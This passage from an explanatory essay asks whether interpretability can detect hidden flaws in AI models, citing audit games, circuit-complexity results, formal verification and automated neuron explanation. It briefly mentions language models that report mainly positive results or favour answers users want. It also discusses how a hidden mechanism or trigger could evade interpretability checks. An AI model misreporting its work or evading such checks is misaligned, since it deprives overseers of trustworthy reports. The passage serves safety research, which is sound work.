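Audits can show that researchers are able to find a mechanism. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several others identified it, some using interpretability tools. But finding a planted flaw does not show that a model has no others. Google DeepMind's team also notes that in one such exercise, the researchers had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

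Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, does not expect current research to produce highly reliable checks on superintelligent systems. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) recommends using interpretability as one layer of defence among several. In an interview quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said he did not think any other method could guarantee that a model was not deceptive. Barez and colleagues point out that a model's reports about itself cannot establish that it has no hidden objectives.

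Combining partial methods helps most when they fail in different cases. If two checks each miss 10% of harmful models, together they miss 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same models. The checks may also become less useful over time. A reply to Gao's essay argues that when developers use an interpretability signal to change their models, they create pressure that favors models whose problems the signal misses. The reply suggests that more complete explanations would hold up better, but nobody has shown this in a large model.

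### Which questions about circuits are hard to compute?

Some questions about a network may take too long to answer, even with unlimited access to it. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies this mathematically for networks made only of MLP layers. It calls a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists for NP-hard problems.

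| Question | For one given input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Does a circuit of at most a given size reproduce the network's output? | Hard | Harder still |
| Does removing some small set of neurons change the output? | Hard | Hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any few neurons from a given set? | Hard | Hard |
| Which circuit works and has at least one neuron it can't do without? | Tractable | Unknown |

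Finding a circuit that works for every possible input is harder than finding one for a single input, because a researcher can check a circuit on one input by running it, while checking it on all inputs is difficult. Adolfi and colleagues think this difficulty helps explain why circuits that look faithful on a dataset often fail elsewhere. Most of the hard problems stay hard in shallow networks, and no fast method can guarantee a circuit arbitrarily close to the smallest possible size.

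A simple binary search solves the tractable question in the table. The researcher lists the neurons in some order, tests the network with half of them removed, and then keeps halving the search range to find a point where removing one more neuron breaks the behaviour. This takes about 20 tests for a million neurons, but the resulting circuit may contain many neurons it doesn't need.

Removing neurons one at a time can also leave some that the network doesn't need. Suppose three neurons output b, a and −a, and the network adds them to get b. Removing either of the last two alone changes the answer, but removing both doesn't. A method that tests only single removals would therefore keep all three.

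These results may matter less in practice than they seem to. They show that no fast method works on every network, which leaves open whether one could work on the networks people train. Training a neural network is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet developers do it routinely. Researchers can translate some of the single-input problems into logic puzzles that existing programs often solve well. They also rarely need the smallest circuit, since a slightly larger one can be nearly as informative. Adolfi and colleagues allow that trained networks might have a structure that makes these problems easier, though they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

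The results for every possible input are more worrying for safety, because a claim that a model has no harmful mechanism has to cover inputs that nobody has tested. Someone who hid a mechanism could also choose a hard case.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) tested whether proposed circuits in small image networks behave like the full network. They gave both the same input and used a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output, to check whether the two outputs stayed close for every possible small change to a given image. Circuits found by testing samples passed in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset, while circuits built with the verifier always passed.

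On a dataset of small photographs, the verified circuits averaged 19 components instead of 16, but finding each one took about 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle the most advanced models. The guarantees also cover only inputs close to the chosen images, so they would not rule out a trigger that looked completely different.

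### What AI agents change

Automation is a good reply to the objection that models have too many parts. If a person took one day to explain each of the 1.3 million MLP neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model, the work would take about 5,200 years. AI agents already write and test neuron descriptions, and if each description cost a dollar, they could describe every neuron for $1.3 million. Researchers could then try to explain a whole model instead of choosing promising parts.

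Checking the results is still difficult. Barez and colleagues recommend that human experts review a random sample of the explanations, for example 5%. For this model, that would be 65,000 descriptions, which would take one person about six years at ten minutes each. A smaller sample would be enough to estimate the overall error rate. If experts found no errors in 3,000 random descriptions, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of all the descriptions were wrong. But 0.1% of the neurons is 1,300, enough to include the whole ten-component mechanism in the earlier example.

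If one language model writes all the explanations, it may also repeat the same mistake in thousands of them, and a second copy of the model may miss it. Barez and colleagues warn that models may report mainly positive results or favour the answer a user seems to want. They recommend repeating the work with different models, testing explanations with interventions, and including some components whose function researchers already know.

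Automation is easier to trust when a computer can check the answer. A verifier's proof is valid no matter who proposed the circuit, and ARC can compare an estimate of a model's accuracy with the measured accuracy without trusting the agent that produced the estimate. ARC plans to automate as much of its research as it can, but researchers still have to decide what to prove. A proof that a model never outputs a particular harmful phrase would not rule out the model giving the same instruction in different words.
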